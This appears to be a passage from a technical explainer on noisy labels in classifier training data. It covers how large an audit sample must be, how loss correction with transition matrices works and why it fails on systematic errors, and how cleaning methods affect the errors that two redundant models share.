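An auditor can only recognise a systematic error after coming across it. If the affected region holds a share r of the inputs, a random sample of n examples includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, n has to be about 3/r. A single wrong label may look like a random error, so the table also shows how many examples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least five.

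| Share of inputs in the region | At least one case | At least five cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 92,000 |

The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent an average of 67 seconds on each image. At that pace, one person would need about 56 hours to review 3,000 images. If the audit finds no errors, and the auditor would have recognised any present, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of labels are wrong.

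The sample has to include labels that the model agrees with. An audit of flagged examples alone could miss the whole region, and the experts found many errors among the ImageNet images that confident learning had not flagged. An auditor who suspects a particular cause can work much faster. If Pomeranians make up a tenth of the dogs, a random sample needs 29 dogs to have a 95% chance of including one, but an auditor who sorts the photographs by breed only has to look at a few of each.

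### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

An audit can also show how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. With that information, engineers can leave the labels alone and change the training. The network outputs probabilities p for the true classes, and the program uses the transition matrix to turn them into probabilities for the recorded labels. It then compares these with the actual label:

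loss = −log [Tᵀ p(x)] for the recorded label

Suppose again that doctors miss 30% of tumours. If the network gives a scan a 0.6 probability of showing a tumour, the program converts this into a 0.42 probability of a positive label. If 42% of similar scans have positive labels, training leaves the output at 0.6 and the network correctly answers "positive". Ordinary training would have produced an output of 0.42, and the network would have answered "negative". With the right matrix and enough data, loss correction removes this reversal region for both channels if engineers apply it to both.

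A matrix that is right on average for each class can still be wrong for a group within a class. In the Pomeranian example, an accurate matrix gives every dog a 90% chance of being labeled "dog". But Pomeranians are never labeled "dog", so the network trained with this correction classifies them as cats.

Engineers could in principle use a different matrix of error rates for each input, but they generally can't work out these matrices from the noisy labels. With K classes, each input has K − 1 unknown true-label probabilities and K(K − 1) unknown error rates. Even with unlimited data, engineers could learn only the K − 1 probabilities of the input's recorded labels. For ten classes, they would have 9 known values from which to determine 99 unknowns.

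*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a three-class example in which an input's recorded labels have probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. These are consistent with true probabilities of about 0.18, 0.59 and 0.23 under one matrix, and about 0.13, 0.70 and 0.17 under another. The second class is the best answer under both, so the ambiguity is harmless here, but it matters for the Pomeranians, whose labels would be the same if they really were cats.

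Repeated labels are a partial solution. Nguyen and colleagues show that 2K − 1 independent labels per input are enough to identify the probabilities for K classes, which means three labels for two classes but 1,999 for a thousand. An earlier theorem, which *InstanT* (2023) uses, requires only three labels per input if they are informative enough to distinguish all the classes. Both results need a further assumption to determine which class is which. Nguyen and colleagues save money by generating the extra labels from similar examples, but the examples most similar to a Pomeranian have the same wrong label.

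Other methods add assumptions about how the errors vary. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar inputs have similar transition matrices. *MIND* (2026) assumes that a small number of error patterns, each with its own matrix, combine to produce the errors at every input. These assumptions can make the matrix identifiable, but one can't tell from the noisy labels alone whether they hold for a given dataset.

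Correcting the loss with a wrong matrix can be worse than not correcting it at all. In Han and colleagues' tests, loss correction was the best method tested at 20% random flips, but with 45% pair errors its accuracy fell to 6.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. On handwritten digits with the same kind of errors, its accuracy was only 0.24%. The estimated matrix probably led the network to choose the wrong class of each pair almost every time.

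### Results on human and automatic labels

Zhu and colleagues ignored the label errors and trained only a linear classifier on image features from a network that had learned without labels. Such a classifier can't easily memorise individual labels. In 2024 the method had the best published results on CIFAR-N, the family of human-labelled datasets that includes CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. It reached the 95.7% accuracy mentioned earlier on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels. The transformer that Li and colleagues trained until it had memorised those same labels got about 72%. The linear classifier works well there because most of the human errors were scattered, but it would still learn any error that its features can separate.

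Removing wrong labels also helps networks that would otherwise memorise them. When Li and colleagues retrained their networks without the examples that the label-swap audit had flagged, accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples didn't produce this gain. Cleaning with confident learning worked about as well as the audit.

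In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested CANOLA, a method that changes labels instead of removing examples. It trains one network on all the data and another on examples whose labels are probably right. At first, these are the examples whose recorded labels match the first network's predictions. Later, both networks' predictions have to match the recorded label. CANOLA then estimates a transition matrix for the classes, trains a network with it, and gradually mixes that network's predictions into the labels.

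The researchers tested CANOLA on five datasets with labels from automatic annotation tools and one with real label errors from the web. On average, it reduced the share of wrong labels by about 25%, so a dataset with 20% wrong labels would typically still have about 15%. It did better than the other correction methods in the study. However, its rule for choosing reliable examples would accept a systematic error that both networks have learned. Its matrix also can't represent an error that affects only part of a class.

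Results in medicine are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on seven medical image datasets. The methods became much less accurate when many labels were wrong or when the errors came from real clinical data. Methods that select examples by their loss had trouble with uneven class sizes, probably because networks learn rare diseases late, so correct labels for those diseases look like errors at first. A modified method with a separate selection threshold for each class did better on the real errors.

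### Effects on one model and on two

These studies mostly measure the accuracy of one model at a time, so each method's effect on the errors two models share has to be inferred from the theory of joint failure. In the table, "both" means that a method should reduce a single model's error and, when applied to two models, the error they share. "Neither" means that it should reduce neither.

| Method | Scattered label errors | Systematic errors in a reversal region |
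|---|---|---|
| confident learning | both | neither, unless the model is too crude to learn the error |
| label-swap audit | both | uncertain |
| Decoupling | both, if errors are few | neither |
| Co-teaching | both | neither |
| majority of several annotators | both | neither |
| linear classifier that ignores the noise | both | neither |
| CANOLA | both | mostly neither |
| loss correction | both, if the matrix is accurate | both, if the matrix is right for the affected inputs |
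| expert, second sensor or later outcome | both | both, if the check covers the region |

Correcting scattered label errors can reduce joint failures by a larger proportion than each model's own errors. In the earlier example, where 30% of cats are labelled "dog" by chance, two memorising models trained on separate data are each wrong on 3% of inputs, and both are wrong on 0.9%. If engineers correct half of the wrong labels in both datasets, each model is wrong on 1.5% of inputs, but both are wrong on only about 0.2%. Models that average over labels don't improve if they have enough data, because they already classified those cats correctly.

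Using the same cleaning tool on both datasets can also create new shared errors. In the example where annotators mislabel 60% of one kind of cat as "dog", a tool that replaces labels with a model's best guess would change the remaining correct labels to "dog" in both datasets. Two models that memorise their labels, and that sometimes disagreed about these cats before the cleaning, would then always give the same wrong answer.

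For a redundant pair, correcting a systematic error in one of the two datasets can be enough. In the earlier example of two channels that each err on 1% of inputs, a shared reversal region covering 0.1% of inputs raised the joint failure rate to about 0.108%. If experts correct one channel's labels in that region, and the channel learns to classify it correctly, the joint failure rate falls to about 0.008%. The other channel still errs there, but the two outputs now differ, so comparing them reveals the error.
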